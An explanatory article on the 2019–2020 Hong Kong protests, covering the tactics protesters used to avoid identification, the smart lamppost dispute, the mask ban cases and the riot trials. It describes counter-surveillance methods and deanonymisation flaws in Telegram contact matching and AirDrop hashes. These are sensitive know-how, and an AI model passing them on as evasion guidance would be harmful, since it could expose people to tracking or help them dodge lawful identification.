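# Hong Kong 2019–2020: how protesters avoided identification, and what ended the movement

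## What were the protests, and how did people hide their identities on the street?

The 2019–2020 Hong Kong protests were the largest and most persistent wave of demonstrations in the city's history. They began over a bill the city's government proposed in February 2019, which would have let it send criminal suspects to mainland China for trial. Britain had handed the city back to China in 1997 on a promise that Hong Kong could keep its own laws for 50 years. Many residents distrusted mainland courts and saw the bill as a way for Beijing to reach activists and critics.

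In a city of about seven million people, organisers counted one million at a march on 9 June and two million at another a week later. Independent estimates came to at most 755,000 and 1.44 million. Between the two marches, on 12 June, tens of thousands surrounded the legislature to stop debate on the bill. Police fired tear gas, and the city's leader, Carrie Lam, called the protesters rioters. The label was serious because rioting carries up to ten years in prison in Hong Kong, where the law defines a riot as an unlawful assembly at which someone taking part commits a breach of the peace. Lam suspended the bill on 15 June and announced its full withdrawal on 4 September. By then protesters had five demands. Besides withdrawal, they wanted the government to take back the riot label, set up an independent inquiry into the police, drop all prosecutions and allow genuine universal suffrage.

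From late July police consistently refused permission for marches, and protests became smaller and more frequent, taking place in neighbourhoods, shopping malls and the airport. In November police besieged protesters on two university campuses. Population surveys found that 36 per cent of residents had taken part by August 2019, and estimates for May 2020 range from 42 to 46 per cent. Most of these people took few risks. In surveys at protests in October and December 2019, between a tenth and a third of those present were willing to take actions such as blocking a police advance. Frontliners, the protesters whose actions risked direct confrontation with police, had the most to lose if anyone recognised them.

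The movement had no central leadership. People proposed tactics and voted on them on LIHKG, an online forum, partly because of what had happened to the leaders of the 2014 Umbrella Movement, which occupied streets for 79 days to demand free elections for the city's leader. Those leaders were public figures, and police kept arresting them long after the streets were clear. In the following years, courts sent a few dozen leading activists to prison. In Reason's October 2019 video report *Hong Kong Protesters Combat the Surveillance State*, Amon Liu of Demosisto, a youth-led party, said that police had used people's personal information in those prosecutions. Many protesters concluded that they should have no leaders who could be arrested and should leave as little trace as possible. Counter-surveillance, meaning anything protesters did to keep the authorities from seeing, recording or identifying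 them, became an ordinary part of going to a protest.

### Masks, goggles and face recognition

Protesters covered their faces from the first weeks. Sam Samuels, a surveillance specialist and former British police officer, explained the danger in BuzzFeed News' *Facial Recognition And Undercover Cops* in August 2019. He said police forces usually have teams who take high-resolution photographs of a crowd. Officers with one good shot of a face could then use face recognition software to compare it with a database of identity-card pictures. Hong Kong's Immigration Department, which holds the pictures, said it did not share them with the police.

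Masks and goggles were also protective equipment, so a photograph of a protester wearing them doesn't show whether the purpose was to block gas or to avoid identification. Protesters had worn them against pepper spray before 2019, and after police fired tear gas on 12 June, many switched to industrial respirators and then to full-face gas masks, according to an August 2019 explainer in Hong Kong Free Press, an online newspaper. People wore gloves to lift barricades and throw back gas canisters, and the gloves also kept them from leaving fingerprints.

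A volunteer first aider told Kim and Li, who wrote for a student magazine at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, that hiding one's identity was "not a matter of privacy". He and his team knew that what they were doing was illegal and did not want to go to jail for it. He did not mind showing his own face, but many of his teammates hid their identities even from one another and used false names.

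The best-known tests of masks against facial recognition software come from the United States. In July 2020 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published results for 89 programs built before COVID-19. NIST staff digitally added masks to faces in a set of about six million photographs, then tested whether each program could tell if a masked face and an uncovered one belonged to the same person. The most accurate programs missed about 0.3 per cent of true matches with uncovered faces and about 5 per cent with masks. Many otherwise competent programs failed in 20 to 50 per cent of cases with masks. Sometimes a program could not extract enough features from the picture to attempt a comparison. Masks that covered more of the nose caused more failures, and black masks caused more than light blue ones.

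These figures probably understate the protection a frontliner had in 2019. NIST tested one-to-one matching, the kind that unlocks a phone. Identifying a stranger in a crowd requires searching for one face in a whole database, which gives a program far more chances to make a mistake, and NIST did not test that. Its tests also used digital masks alone, without goggles, helmets or dark streets.

The protection did not last. NIST's *Face Recognition Software Shows Improvement in Recognizing Masked Faces* reports that by December 2020 some developers had cut their error rates to as little as a tenth of what they had been. The best programs made errors on 2.4 to 5 per cent of masked faces, about the same rate as the technology had on bare faces in 2017. These tests again used one-to-one matching.

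Research from 2026 shows that face coverings still hinder facial recognition, though much less than they once did. *MGFace* (Che, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) notes that accuracy "often degrades significantly" when something covers part of the face. Its program first checks whether the person is wearing a mask and, if so, concentrates on the upper face. On a set of masked test photographs, it identified the right person more than 80 per cent of the time when built on one widely used recognition model, and more than 90 per cent when built on another. *PLGSA-Transformer* (2026) describes a 2025 model that reached 95 per cent, although on its makers' own images and by their own rules. The paper also describes a 2021 program that did substantially worse in open-set tests, where the person in the picture may not be in the database.

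A police search through pictures of a crowd is an open-set problem, meaning that some of the people pictured may not be in the database, so the 90 and 95 per cent figures can't be assumed to apply on the street. These are academic systems, though, and a commercial one may well do better. A mask alone would hide someone's identity less well today than it did in 2019.

### Umbrellas, clothing, lasers, cameras and tickets

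The 2014 movement took its name from the umbrellas protesters used as shields against pepper spray. In 2019 protesters also used them against rubber bullets and sponge grenades, to jam train doors, and increasingly to block the view of cameras, including CCTV. Hong Kong Free Press reported that when somebody was about to pull out a street railing or start a fire, others would shout "it's raining!" and people would run over to cover the spot. Nobody seems to have measured how well this screening worked. An umbrella can hide an act from most angles while it is happening, but it does not hide the person arriving beforehand or leaving afterwards.

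Black clothing helped protesters avoid identification. An officer reviewing footage can follow a red jacket from street to street, but can't easily follow one black T-shirt among thousands. Protesters shared tips on where to find basic items for under HK$100, and sympathisers donated shirts in other colours so that people could change before going home. On 3 August, some changed inside Yau Ma Tei metro station.

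Dressing alike in black made it harder for police to pick out protesters, but it also made it hard for protesters to spot undercover police. In mid-August police confirmed for the first time that they had used undercover officers. A man in a yellow hard hat and black shirt who had pressed his knee into a protester's back during an arrest in Causeway Bay turned out to be part of the police operation. BuzzFeed News reported that the day after the police confirmation, protesters occupying the airport assaulted and held two men they took for infiltrators. One was a reporter for the *Global Times*, a state-backed mainland newspaper. Protesters apologised the next day.

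Lasers got the most excited coverage abroad. One widely shared tweet called them "a cyber war against Chinese artificial intelligence", and Reason reported that demonstrators used green lasers to destroy sensors. Samuels said a laser could damage a camera's chip, but these were more likely just preventing a clear picture. Protesters also used them to annoy and distract officers, who had strobe lights and laser pointers of their own. Some officers put tape on their helmets, apparently to protect against the beams. In August police arrested a student leader who had bought ten lasers on suspicion of possessing offensive weapons, but later released him.

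Some protesters attacked the cameras themselves. They smashed those at the front doors of the legislature before breaking in on 1 July, and sprayed paint over lenses elsewhere. This disabled those cameras, but it was a small part of the damage. According to government figures in South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong protests*, replacing security cameras cost HK$1.6 million out of a repair bill for public facilities of more than HK$66 million, while 740 sets of traffic lights cost HK$40 million. Much of the destruction plainly had purposes other than avoiding identification. There were also always other cameras, including the ones people carried. On the afternoon of the break-in, one protester stood in the street with a cardboard sign that read "No Photo" in English and Cantonese.

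Protesters could also be traced on their way home. Hong Kong residents use the Octopus card to pay for trains and for almost anything in shops, and the card stores personal and usage data. Protesters switched to single-journey tickets and often taped spare ones to the ticket machines for strangers, as both a precaution and a form of mutual aid. These tickets kept a journey from being linked to a registered card, but they gave no protection against station cameras or tracking through the passenger's phone. Samuels said that in their place he would cover his face and leave his phone at home. Leaving the phone was hard, since protesters depended on their phones for nearly all their information about where the police were.

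### The smart lampposts

The fiercest argument over surveillance that summer was about smart lampposts, which are street lights with sensors, cameras and wireless equipment. Hong Kong planned about 400 and had installed the first 50 in Kowloon Bay, Kai Tak and Kwun Tong by July 2019, according to the government news report *Smart lamppost functions explained* (2019). Officials said the lampposts would collect data on weather, air quality and traffic, that their cameras would face only public areas, and that they had no face recognition.

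The Hong Kong government (2019) also said on 12 August that some of the smart lampposts' functions were on hold: cameras to catch illegal dumping, cameras to collect number plates, and Bluetooth detectors to time traffic. On 23 August the technology minister, Nicholas Yang, said that a computer inside each lamppost analysed the raw data within one second and then deleted it (Hong Kong government, *Smart lamppost system clarified*, 2019).

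Few on the forums believed any of this. For *Networked disobedience to smart city development*, a 2025 case study, Ting gathered the LIHKG discussions of the lampposts from June 2019 to January 2020, a total of 169 threads and 14,787 posts. Two theories dominated. In 79 threads, people alleged that the lampposts were helping police identify and track protesters, and the phrase "facial recognition" came up 98 times. In 81, they described the lampposts as the start of a wider system of political control on the mainland model, with 240 mentions of a "credit system" and comparisons to Xinjiang, where China keeps the Uighur minority under close surveillance. The writer Zeynep Tufekci heard the same comparison from protesters she interviewed, according to Privacy International's *Hong Kong protests become digital arms race against authorities*.

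Another rumour was that the posts could read the chips in residents' new identity cards. The government replied that nothing could read those chips from more than 10 centimetres away. Some forum users still recommended wrapping the cards in foil.

On 24 August, the day after Yang's assurance, protesters attacked the lampposts. Privacy International's *Hong Kong protesters cut down and study the city's smart lampposts* reports that 20 were cut down, but South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong protesters cast ‘dark day’ over city’s innovation sector* and Ting both give about 20 damaged. The most detailed count is in *Police Sidestep Smart Lamppost Woes with Private Project* (2020), from the local transport news site Transit Jam. It reports that 20 were damaged along Sheung Yuet Road, of which only one came down completely, and another ten were damaged near Kwun Tong town centre a few weeks later.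 The claim of 20 cut down seems to be a garbled version of 20 damaged. The 20 damaged on 24 August were two-fifths of the city's smart lampposts at the time.

Protesters took the fallen post apart and put pictures of the insides online. One picture showed a part labelled "BLE Locator", which sounded suspicious. At 2.50 the next morning, the Hong Kong government's *OGCIO clarifies BLE Locator Model* (2019) explained that the part was a Bluetooth beacon, meant to give the public a more precise position than GPS. Such a beacon sends out a signal that a nearby phone can use to work out its own location. It differs from the Bluetooth traffic detectors, which pick up signals from passing devices and which the government had put on hold.

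Demosisto's activists also examined components. They found an Ethernet switch that, according to Reason, could conceivably have connected to the mainland's surveillance network, and parts from a company known to supply surveillance technology to the Chinese government. This is weak evidence, because Ethernet switches are ordinary networking components and knowing who made a part does little to establish what it does in a lamppost.

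Taking a post apart could not have ruled out face recognition either, because the software can run on a distant computer using pictures from any connected camera. People had to decide whether to believe officials. In a poll of 1,023 residents that August, cited by Kim and Li, 50.8 per cent expressed extreme distrust of the government.

The beacon also bore the name of its supplier, Ticktack Technology, a small local subcontractor. Protesters published personal details of its directors and staff. The Hong Kong government (2019) said that by 26 August the firm had decided to finish its work on the existing 50 posts and supply no more, because of threats to the safety of family members. Publishing those details delayed the project more than sawing down posts could, at the expense of people whose role was to supply and install a positioning device.

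For a time the protesters got much of what they wanted. The Hong Kong government (2020) announced that an expert committee, which reported in March 2020, supported continuing the scheme but recommended more privacy-friendly substitutes for the cameras and Bluetooth detectors. The committee had no privacy objection to the beacons. The work then slowed. In August 2021, according to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ11*, a written answer to a legislator, officials were still reviewing sites for the remaining 350 or so posts and planning to test laser-based sensors in place of cameras.

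The committee's advice applied only to the lampposts, however. Transit Jam found that police had been running a separate trial of traffic cameras with artificial intelligence for at least a year, and that the government office in charge of the lampposts did not know about it. The trial's leader said that the system sent no raw images or identifying data to police. When protests came close, the project moved from the business district to quieter Sha Tin.

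The government told legislators in May 2024 (*LCQ20*) that it had completed the lamppost scheme in December 2023, with more than 400 posts in place at an average cost of about HK$140,000 each. No one who examined the lampposts found face recognition, so the evidence favours the government on what they did in 2019. The protesters' worry about what the posts might carry later was better founded. The Digital Policy Office's *Multi-functional Smart Lampposts* now lists police CCTV cameras among the equipment, to assist in "crime prevention, crime detection and crowd management". The office's change log dates the first CCTV entry to 31 May 2024. Cameras to catch illegal dumping, one of the functions that officials had shelved in 2019, were added to the list in March 2025.

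## How did protesters organise by phone without giving their names?

Protesters who covered their faces usually still carried a phone, which held their contacts, messages and photographs. In an AFP report that Hong Kong Free Press published in June 2019, many said they turned off location tracking before a protest and deleted conversations afterwards. One woman who had gone back to help clean up the streets thought she might delete even her Facebook post calling for helpers, in case it made her a suspect.

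For *Collective Information Security in Large-Scale Urban Protests* (2021), Albrecht, Jensen and colleagues interviewed 11 people from Hong Kong about how protesters used their phones. They held the interviews by audio or video call between December 2019 and July 2020. Seven of the 11 had been on the front line. The team had approached more than 60 people, but many declined for their own safety, partly because Beijing was bringing in the National Security Law, which among other things punishes collusion with foreign forces. Others felt they did not know enough about the technology. The 11 who agreed therefore probably understood security better than most protesters. Their accounts are good evidence that a method existed but don't reliably show how many people used it.

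### Why protesters chose Telegram

All 11 used Telegram, a messaging app, and most also used WhatsApp. Several brought up Signal, an app that security specialists rate highly, but few protesters seem to have adopted it. Albrecht and colleagues' description of the three apps helps to explain why. Around the time of the protests, their group chats compared as follows:

| | Telegram | WhatsApp | Signal |
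|---|---|---|---|
| Largest group | 200,000 | 256 | 1,000 |
| Members can hide their phone numbers from one another | Yes | No | No |
| Administrators can delete other members' messages | Yes | No | No |
| End-to-end encryption in groups | No | Yes | Yes |

Protesters' main objection to Signal was that using it meant sharing their phone numbers. One interviewee saw no point in covering your face at a protest and then handing out your number. WhatsApp had the same drawback, but people already had it and reserved it for small groups of friends.

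Protesters also used Telegram polls to vote on whether to stay or where to go next. Early in the movement, people debated and voted on broad strategy on the LIHKG forum, where only users with a Hong Kong email address could post. But the forum was too slow for decisions in the street, and protesters knew that police were reading it. Telegram polls let a crowd vote on the spot and often drew several thousand votes, though the crowd rarely all followed the winning option. Nobody could tell who had voted, and interviewees thought the polls also spread the risk of arrest across everyone who took part.

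The last row of the table shows that protesters gave up end-to-end encryption in group chats. With end-to-end encryption, only the people in a conversation can read it. Telegram offered this only as an option in chats between two people. Telegram encrypted group messages on their way to and from its servers, but the company could read them. Albrecht and colleagues compare this level of confidentiality to Facebook Messenger's. One interviewee wrongly believed that a group could turn on end-to-end encryption.

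Protesters were therefore trusting Telegram not to hand over their conversations, and relying on the Hong Kong and Chinese authorities being unable to reach its servers. This reliance may have done them little harm, because the breaches that people described in 2019 mostly involved police officers joining groups or getting into a member's phone, which end-to-end encryption does not prevent.

### Open groups and closed groups

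The largest groups the interviewees described had up to 50,000 members and were open to the public. Everyone in the study assumed that police were in them, so members tried to hide their identities rather than their conversations. They used pseudonyms, second phones and separate SIM cards, and sometimes several people shared one account to look like a single person.

In August 2019 Oiwan Lam, a media activist, told Digital Asia Hub, a research group, that police had entered several very large groups and spread false information during protests. She thought this had contributed to a crackdown on 11 August. Police arrested 15 people that night in an undercover operation in Causeway Bay, according to the South China Morning Post's *Elite police ‘raptor’ squad went undercover to target radical Hong Kong protesters*, but the operation does not show that police used chat groups to steer anyone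 there. Albrecht and colleagues' interviewees also attributed several arrests to infiltration of the large groups, but thought it disrupted the protests very little. Crowds could vote and move quickly enough that it mattered less if police saw the result.

Frontliners shared their plans only within groups of about five to 30 people. During the Umbrella Movement they could check a stranger's Facebook profile, but people on Telegram used pseudonyms, so frontliners relied on meeting in person. Newcomers typically worked alongside a group at several protests before joining its chat, which could take weeks or months. One interviewee listened for whether a newcomer was "chanting the right slogan". Another belonged to a Telegram group of 26 and a smaller WhatsApp group of the six members who had met first. Some groups accepted a useful person on one member's word, though others disliked this.

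### When police arrested a member

These groups expected arrests and prepared for them. No interviewee described any case from beginning to end, but their combined accounts show a routine.

Before a frontliner went out, a friend who was staying away agreed to keep watch. The frontliner might share a live location through WhatsApp or Life360, a family location-tracking app. If the marker disappeared when the phone should still have had battery, the friend would call. If nobody answered and the others could not find the person in the street, they checked the last known location and assumed an arrest. One interviewee sent a text every hour asking "are you safe?" and assumed the worst after two or three hours without a reply. Another scheduled a Telegram message before going out and cancelled it after getting home. If the message was sent, the group knew that something was wrong.

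The administrator then removed the missing member from the group and deleted the group's messages, which would also delete them from that person's phone. Others arranged a lawyer. If the missing member was an administrator, another administrator could take away that person's powers, which was one reason most groups had several administrators.

The deletion worked only if the seized phone stayed online until it received the instruction. Police could keep the messages by disconnecting the phone first, and they had more reason to disconnect it as the trick became better known.

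Sharing live locations was also risky. WhatsApp and Life360 users could not delete their location data from another person's phone, so police who had one member's phone might be able to track the rest of the group. The data could also show that someone had been in a place where their presence might count as a crime. Protesters were using single-journey train tickets to avoid leaving this kind of trail, but they accepted the risk of sharing locations because a friend who knew about an arrest could send help.

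Frontliners often could not take the train home because stations had closed or police were making arrests there. Volunteers picked them up in cars, which people called "school buses". One driver told The National, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, that he could not be a frontliner because he was not young and was "a little bit fat", but he could drive.

Drivers sent their licence details to the administrator of a Telegram group, who matched them with passengers. The passenger received the licence number but knew neither the driver nor the administrator. The check could confirm a driver's identity but couldn't rule out that the driver was a police officer. Several interviewees said they knew of undercover officers who had posed as drivers and made arrests. The study gives no names or dates for these cases, so it is impossible to say how common they were. Every frontliner in the study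 had used the scheme anyway, and they said they had no choice but to trust it.

### AirDrop

Phones were least reliable in large crowds, when protesters most needed them. One interviewee said that a million people in one place "just makes it impossible to communicate". Some protesters went back to text messages and hand signals. Foreign media reported a surge in downloads of Bridgefy, an app that passes messages from phone to phone without the internet, but nobody in the study had got it to work.

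AirDrop was more useful. This Apple feature finds other Apple devices nearby by Bluetooth and sends them files over a direct Wi-Fi connection. It needs no mobile signal, and its range is typically 10 to 30 metres, according to Ale Ebrahim and Tippenhauer (2026), in *Protocol Prying*. Users could choose to accept files from everyone or only from their contacts. The writer and lawyer Antony Dapiran described in the New Statesman how commuters on the metro received slogans and advertisements for the next rally. As one protest was ending, his phone began to ping with the message "Leave together at 7:00".

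On 7 July protesters marched through Tsim Sha Tsui, a district popular with tourists, to reach visitors from mainland China, where censors had removed news of the movement. They used AirDrop to send leaflets in simplified Chinese characters, which are used on the mainland but generally not in Hong Kong. Quartz reported that some of the leaflets contained codes that looked like those for collecting money through Chinese payment apps, but gave people who scanned them information about the extradition bill.

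AirDrop senders could change the name of their device, as South China Morning Post noted, which made the service seem anonymous. But Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2024) explains that when a phone looks for people to send to, it also transmits a hash of the sender's phone number or email address. A hash is a code calculated from a piece of data, and nobody can directly turn it back into the original. The receiving phone compares the hash with those of its own contacts to check whether the sender is among them.

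There are only a few billion phone numbers, so anyone with enough computing power can calculate the hash of every one in advance and then look up the number behind a given hash. The receiving phone apparently also keeps the hashes in its logs, so an investigator can recover them long after the transfer.

Researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt told Apple about the flaw in May 2019, a month before the first million-strong march. They published a replacement method in 2021, but TU Darmstadt's *Failing to act* (2024) reports that Apple had still not fixed the flaw. In January 2024, Beijing's justice bureau announced that experts had used device logs to identify AirDrop senders and had helped police find several suspects. Taipei Times (2024) reported that the bureau did not mention any arrests or convictions.

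There is no evidence that anyone traced a Hong Kong protester this way in 2019. In 2022 Apple changed AirDrop, first in China and later worldwide, so that phones stopped accepting files from everyone after ten minutes. The change made it harder to send leaflets to strangers, but it did not remove the hashes that could identify the sender. Apple had not adopted the Darmstadt method by 2026, according to Ale Ebrahim and Tippenhauer.

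### Attacks on the apps and their administrators

The first known attack on the movement's chat groups was the arrest of Ivan Ip, a 22-year-old student who helped run a Telegram group called "International Waters". Police, who suspected him of conspiring to commit a public nuisance, went to his home at about 8 p.m. on 11 June 2019. Ip said they made him unlock his phone and export a list of the group's 20,000 to 30,000 members, according to Global Voices' *In Hong Kong, authorities arrest the administrator of a Telegram protest group* (2019). He said he had attended none of the recent protests and had only passed on public information. The other administrators shut the group down.

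The next day a flood of junk requests disrupted Telegram itself, though it could not reveal who was using the service. According to Hong Kong Free Press (2019), Telegram's chief executive, Pavel Durov, said that most of the requests came from China and that earlier attacks of this size (200 to 400 gigabits a second) had also coincided with protests in Hong Kong. The timing makes a political motive likely, but the origin of the traffic does not prove who ordered the attack.

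A flaw that became public on 23 August was more dangerous to individuals. Telegram let users upload their phone contacts to find friends on the app. Someone could save thousands of guessed numbers as contacts, join a public group and see which numbers belonged to its members, including members who had hidden theirs. Police could then ask the phone company who owned each number. Hong Kong engineers tested the method with 10,000 numbers, according to Coconuts, a regional news site. Telegram initially replied that "There is no bug" because the app was designed to work with phone contacts, according to ForkLog.

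A person with direct knowledge of the matter told Reuters that Telegram had found signs that Hong Kong or mainland authorities might have uploaded phone numbers. It was unclear whether they had identified anyone, according to Global News' *Telegram, encrypted messaging app, takes steps to protect Hong Kong protesters*, which carried the Reuters report. On 5 September, in *Scheduled Messages, Reminders, Custom Cloud Themes and More Privacy*, Telegram announced a setting that stopped strangers from matching a number to a profile, but users had to turn it on. A prepaid SIM card not registered to its owner gave some protection even without this setting.

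Protesters also lost an iPhone app that helped them avoid police. HKmap.live let people mark police, tear gas and blocked roads on a shared map. Apple rejected it several times, then approved it in early October. On 8 October the *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, accused Apple of "protecting rioters", and Apple removed the app the next day, according to Barrett's *Apple Removes Hong Kong Protest Map From App Store* (2019). Apple said that people had used it to ambush police and to prey on residents where there were no officers. Its chief executive, Tim Cook, told staff that this information came from Hong Kong police and from users, according to the South China Morning Post's *Apple CEO Tim Cook defends decision to remove Hong Kong mapping app* (2019). The developer said there was no evidence of any ambush. Protesters could still use the map through its website and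 Android version.

Thousands of anonymous voters shared in decisions, but the administrators still faced the most lasting danger. Albrecht and colleagues conclude that they had become the anonymous leaders of a supposedly leaderless movement. Hong Kong Free Press (2022) reported that in August 2020 police arrested Ng Man-ho, the owner of SUCK Channel, a public Telegram channel with more than 100,000 members. A court convicted him of conspiring to incite arson, rioting and other crimes. The judge jailed him for six and a half years in May 2022, even though he had posted no messages on the channel himself, according to RTHK's *Telegram group admin jailed for conspiring to incite* (2022).

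## Did the mask ban and police technology expose the protesters?

On 4 October 2019 Carrie Lam announced a ban on covering one's face at public gatherings, which took effect at midnight. She made the regulation under the Emergency Regulations Ordinance, a 1922 law that lets the city's leader and her advisers make "any regulations whatsoever" in an emergency or a time of public danger. The legislature could repeal the regulation afterwards but did not have to approve it first. Lam said Hong Kong was in "serious public danger" but not in a state of emergency.

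The mask ban covered anything likely to prevent identification, including face paint, according to the Hong Kong Court of Final Appeal's judgment in *Kwok Wing Hang v Chief Executive in Council* (2020). The ban applied at unlawful assemblies, unauthorised assemblies, public meetings of more than 50 people and processions of more than 30. An assembly is unlawful when three or more people behave in a way likely to make others fear violence. It is unauthorised when it goes ahead without police permission or people disobey police orders there. The ban also applied to meetings and processions that police had allowed, so someone could commit an offence by wearing a mask on a peaceful, approved march.

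The maximum penalty for breaking the mask ban was a year in prison and a fine of HK$25,000. People could defend themselves by showing a reasonable excuse, such as safety at work, religion or an existing health condition. Police could order anyone in a public place to remove a mask for an identity check, and could pull it off if the person refused. Refusing carried up to six months in prison.

By 7 October police had arrested 77 people under the ban, the youngest aged 12, according to Coconuts' *Police confirm 77 people arrested over controversial mask ban since Friday*. They accused 74 of covering their faces at an unlawful assembly and the other three of refusing to unmask. Police could have arrested most of these people without the new law, since taking part in an unlawful assembly was already a crime. The first two people to appear in court, a male student and a 38-year-old woman, also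 faced an unlawful assembly charge, which carried up to three years in prison.

The security secretary had promised that journalists could keep their gas masks, but videos showed officers ordering reporters to take them off. A police spokesman said officers needed time to get used to the law.

### Three courts, three results

Twenty-four legislators challenged the ban on the day it took effect. The courts ruled as follows:

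| | High Court, November 2019 | Court of Appeal, April 2020 | Court of Final Appeal, December 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the emergency law | Unconstitutional | Constitutional | Constitutional |
| Ban at unlawful assemblies | Void, along with the whole regulation | Valid | Valid |
| Ban at unauthorised assemblies | Disproportionate | Valid | Valid |
| Ban at approved meetings and marches | Disproportionate | Disproportionate | Valid |
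| Police power to order masks off | Disproportionate | Disproportionate | No appeal, so still void |

The High Court judges held that only the legislature could make general laws, and that the emergency law gave too much of this power to the city's leader. The top court disagreed, reasoning that the leader must act in good faith and that both the courts and the legislature could still check any regulation she made, according to the Hong Kong Department of Justice's *Summary of Judgment* (2020).

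The top court justified banning masks even at approved marches as a way to prevent violence. Of the 103 gatherings police had allowed between June and early October, 28 had ended in violence. The judges said that masked protesters mixed with peaceful crowds, and that anonymity emboldened those protesters and the people who helped them. They also said that an order to disperse came too late once a crowd had turned violent.

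Lawyers for the challengers pointed out that about 70 per cent of the approved gatherings had stayed peaceful. They also cited the United Nations Human Rights Committee, which says states should generally allow people to protest anonymously and mentions new surveillance technologies as one reason people might want to. The court replied that covering one's face "does not lie at the heart of the right to peaceful assembly", because people can demonstrate without a mask. It called the ban a relatively minor restriction in the circumstances. This reasoning assumes that peaceful marchers have little to fear if the authorities recognise them, which many people in Hong Kong did not believe.

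The police lost the power to order people to remove their masks. The government stopped defending it after the Court of Appeal found that officers already had enough power to demand proof of identity.

When the top court upheld the mask ban on 21 December 2020, masks were compulsory because of the pandemic. The ban exempted masks worn for health reasons, so the two rules did not contradict each other outright, but a protester might have to persuade a police officer that the mask was for health. Hong Kong Free Press' *Hong Kong security chief defends ongoing protest mask ban* (2023) reports that the pandemic rule ended on 1 March 2023 and the 2019 ban stayed. Three weeks later, the security secretary, Chris Tang, told legislators that the government would keep the ban "for the time being" because of continuing risks to national security (Hong Kong Government's *LCQ2*).

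### Did the ban unmask anyone?

The government's own evidence suggests that frontliners ignored the mask ban. A security official defending the ban as necessary told the courts that people with covered faces had carried out all the violence that followed it in October and November 2019. Frontliners already risked ten years in prison for rioting, so the threat of another year for wearing a mask probably made little difference. People who went only to approved marches had more reason to obey.

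Police arrested people at almost three times the daily rate after the ban. According to the Hong Kong Court of Final Appeal, they arrested 2,137 people in the 118 days before it and 2,184 in the first 41 days after it. But the clashes also became larger and police made more mass arrests, so these figures don't show that the ban helped officers identify anyone.

It is also unknown how many people escaped prosecution because of their masks. When legislators asked in November 2019, the government replied that it kept no statistics on people whom police had arrested but prosecutors could not charge because covered faces made the case impossible to prove, according to the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Follow-up to Meetings* (2019). The top court accepted that masks had hampered police investigations, and the challengers did not dispute it, but nobody had measured by how much.

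### What face recognition did police have in 2019?

By October 2019, police had been able to use face recognition software from the Sydney company iOmniscient for at least three years, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg (*Hong Kong police already have AI tech that can recognise faces*, Bloomberg report carried by The Star, 2019). The company's engineers had trained dozens of officers. The software could scan video, including CCTV footage, and match faces and number plates with a police database. Bloomberg could not establish whether police were using it on protesters.

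The official denials about the smart lampposts did not cover this software. The Standard's *Police consider facial recognition technology in expanding surveillance network* reports that much later, when the government was planning tens of thousands of new street cameras, Tang told legislators that police were still studying which face recognition technology to use and what resources it would need. If that was accurate, police probably did not run face recognition routinely across street cameras in 2019. They could still have used iOmniscient's software to search recorded video for a particular suspect.

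Police could also identify people from pictures without software. *Masked protest can turn into criminal offense in HK* (Macau Daily Times, 2016) describes how, after a 2016 riot in the Mong Kok district, a special police team went through surveillance footage and published photographs of masked suspects so that the public could help name them. This could work even when a mask prevented software from identifying someone, because a friend or neighbour may recognise the person's build, walk or shoes.

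### How people were convicted of rioting

The riot trials are the best evidence of what went wrong for protesters. Many defendants had been in places where police surrounded a crowd and arrested nearly everyone in it. Police did not have to find these people afterwards and could identify them by asking for their identity cards. Proving what each of them had done was harder.

Early on, most defendants who contested the charge were acquitted. In a 2023 analysis of court judgments, Hong Kong Free Press found that judges convicted only six of the first 25. Prosecutors had proved that five of the six took a direct part in violence or arson. The sixth, in full protest gear, had been running from police when a companion attacked an officer. Some of the 19 acquitted defendants had also worn black clothes, helmets or gas masks, but the judges wanted direct proof that they had taken part, so dressing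 like other protesters still helped a defendant at this stage.

Two rulings in 2021, which arose from the acquittal of Henry Tong and two others, settled what "taking part" in a riot meant. The trial judge had refused to apply joint enterprise, a doctrine under which someone who shares in a criminal plan can be guilty of what the others do. On 25 March 2021 the Court of Appeal held that the doctrine applied, even to people who were not at the scene. It also said that actively encouraging a riot was a crime, though merely being present was not.

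Tong took the case to the Court of Final Appeal, which gave its judgment on 4 November. He won on one point. The court ruled that prosecutors could not use the basic form of joint enterprise to convict people of rioting if they were not at the scene, though they could still charge them with offences such as conspiracy or incitement. For people at the scene, the court confirmed a broad test, under which they took part if they breached the peace themselves or did something to facilitate, assist or encourage those who did. Presence alone was still not enough, but encouragement could consist of "words, signs or actions".

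In practice, judges treated clothing as a form of encouragement. Hong Kong Free Press counted 208 defendants who had pleaded not guilty and whose cases ended after the top court's ruling and before February 2023. Judges convicted 154 of them of assisting or encouraging a riot, or intending to, without finding that they had been violent. In 145 of these cases, the judges said the defendant had encouraged others partly by wearing similar clothes or protective gear. Six people had brought medical supplies, such as saline to rinse tear gas from the eyes.

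The largest example is the round-up in Yau Ma Tei on 18 November 2019, when crowds were trying to reach protesters trapped in the nearby Polytechnic University. The activist Brian Kern describes it in *The Hong Kong Riot Trials*, using figures from The Witness, an independent court-reporting site. Police arrested 213 people. Seven fled before trial, and courts convicted 200 of the remaining 206. In 195 of the 200 cases, The Witness found that prosecutors had presented no evidence of a violent or aggressive act by the defendant. Of the other five defendants, two had confronted police and three had petrol bombs and lighters.

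The belongings and clothing of the people arrested were more useful to prosecutors. Ninety-eight had protective gear such as gloves, masks or umbrellas, 53 wore black or dark clothes, and 35 carried items such as scissors, ropes or laser pens.

Kern openly sympathises with the defendants and attended many of the protests. The figures also do not rule out that some defendants were violent without anyone seeing it, and when a defendant pleads guilty, prosecutors do not have to present a full case. But the finding shows that the courts could imprison these people, whether or not they were innocent, without establishing what any one of them had done behind a mask.

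Police also arrested 96 people on two roads in Admiralty on 29 September 2019. One fled, and courts convicted the other 95. According to Kern, about 70 per cent of these cases had no evidence of a violent act.

By June 2024, The Witness had counted 396 people convicted after contesting a riot charge and 83 acquitted, a conviction rate of about 83 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for the first 25 defendants. Kern also blames the rise on a campaign in pro-Beijing newspapers against judges who acquitted protesters, and that pressure is difficult to separate from the effect of the rulings. Neither explanation involves better facial recognition technology.

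Clothing that hid someone from cameras could therefore help convict them if police caught them at the scene. This was still happening in June 2026, when a court convicted a 28-year-old woman of rioting in Wan Chai on 31 August 2019. A judge had acquitted her in 2021, but prosecutors appealed and won a retrial. According to Kern, the evidence was that she wore black and a gas mask, had an umbrella and a hiking pole, and seemed to be trying to get away.

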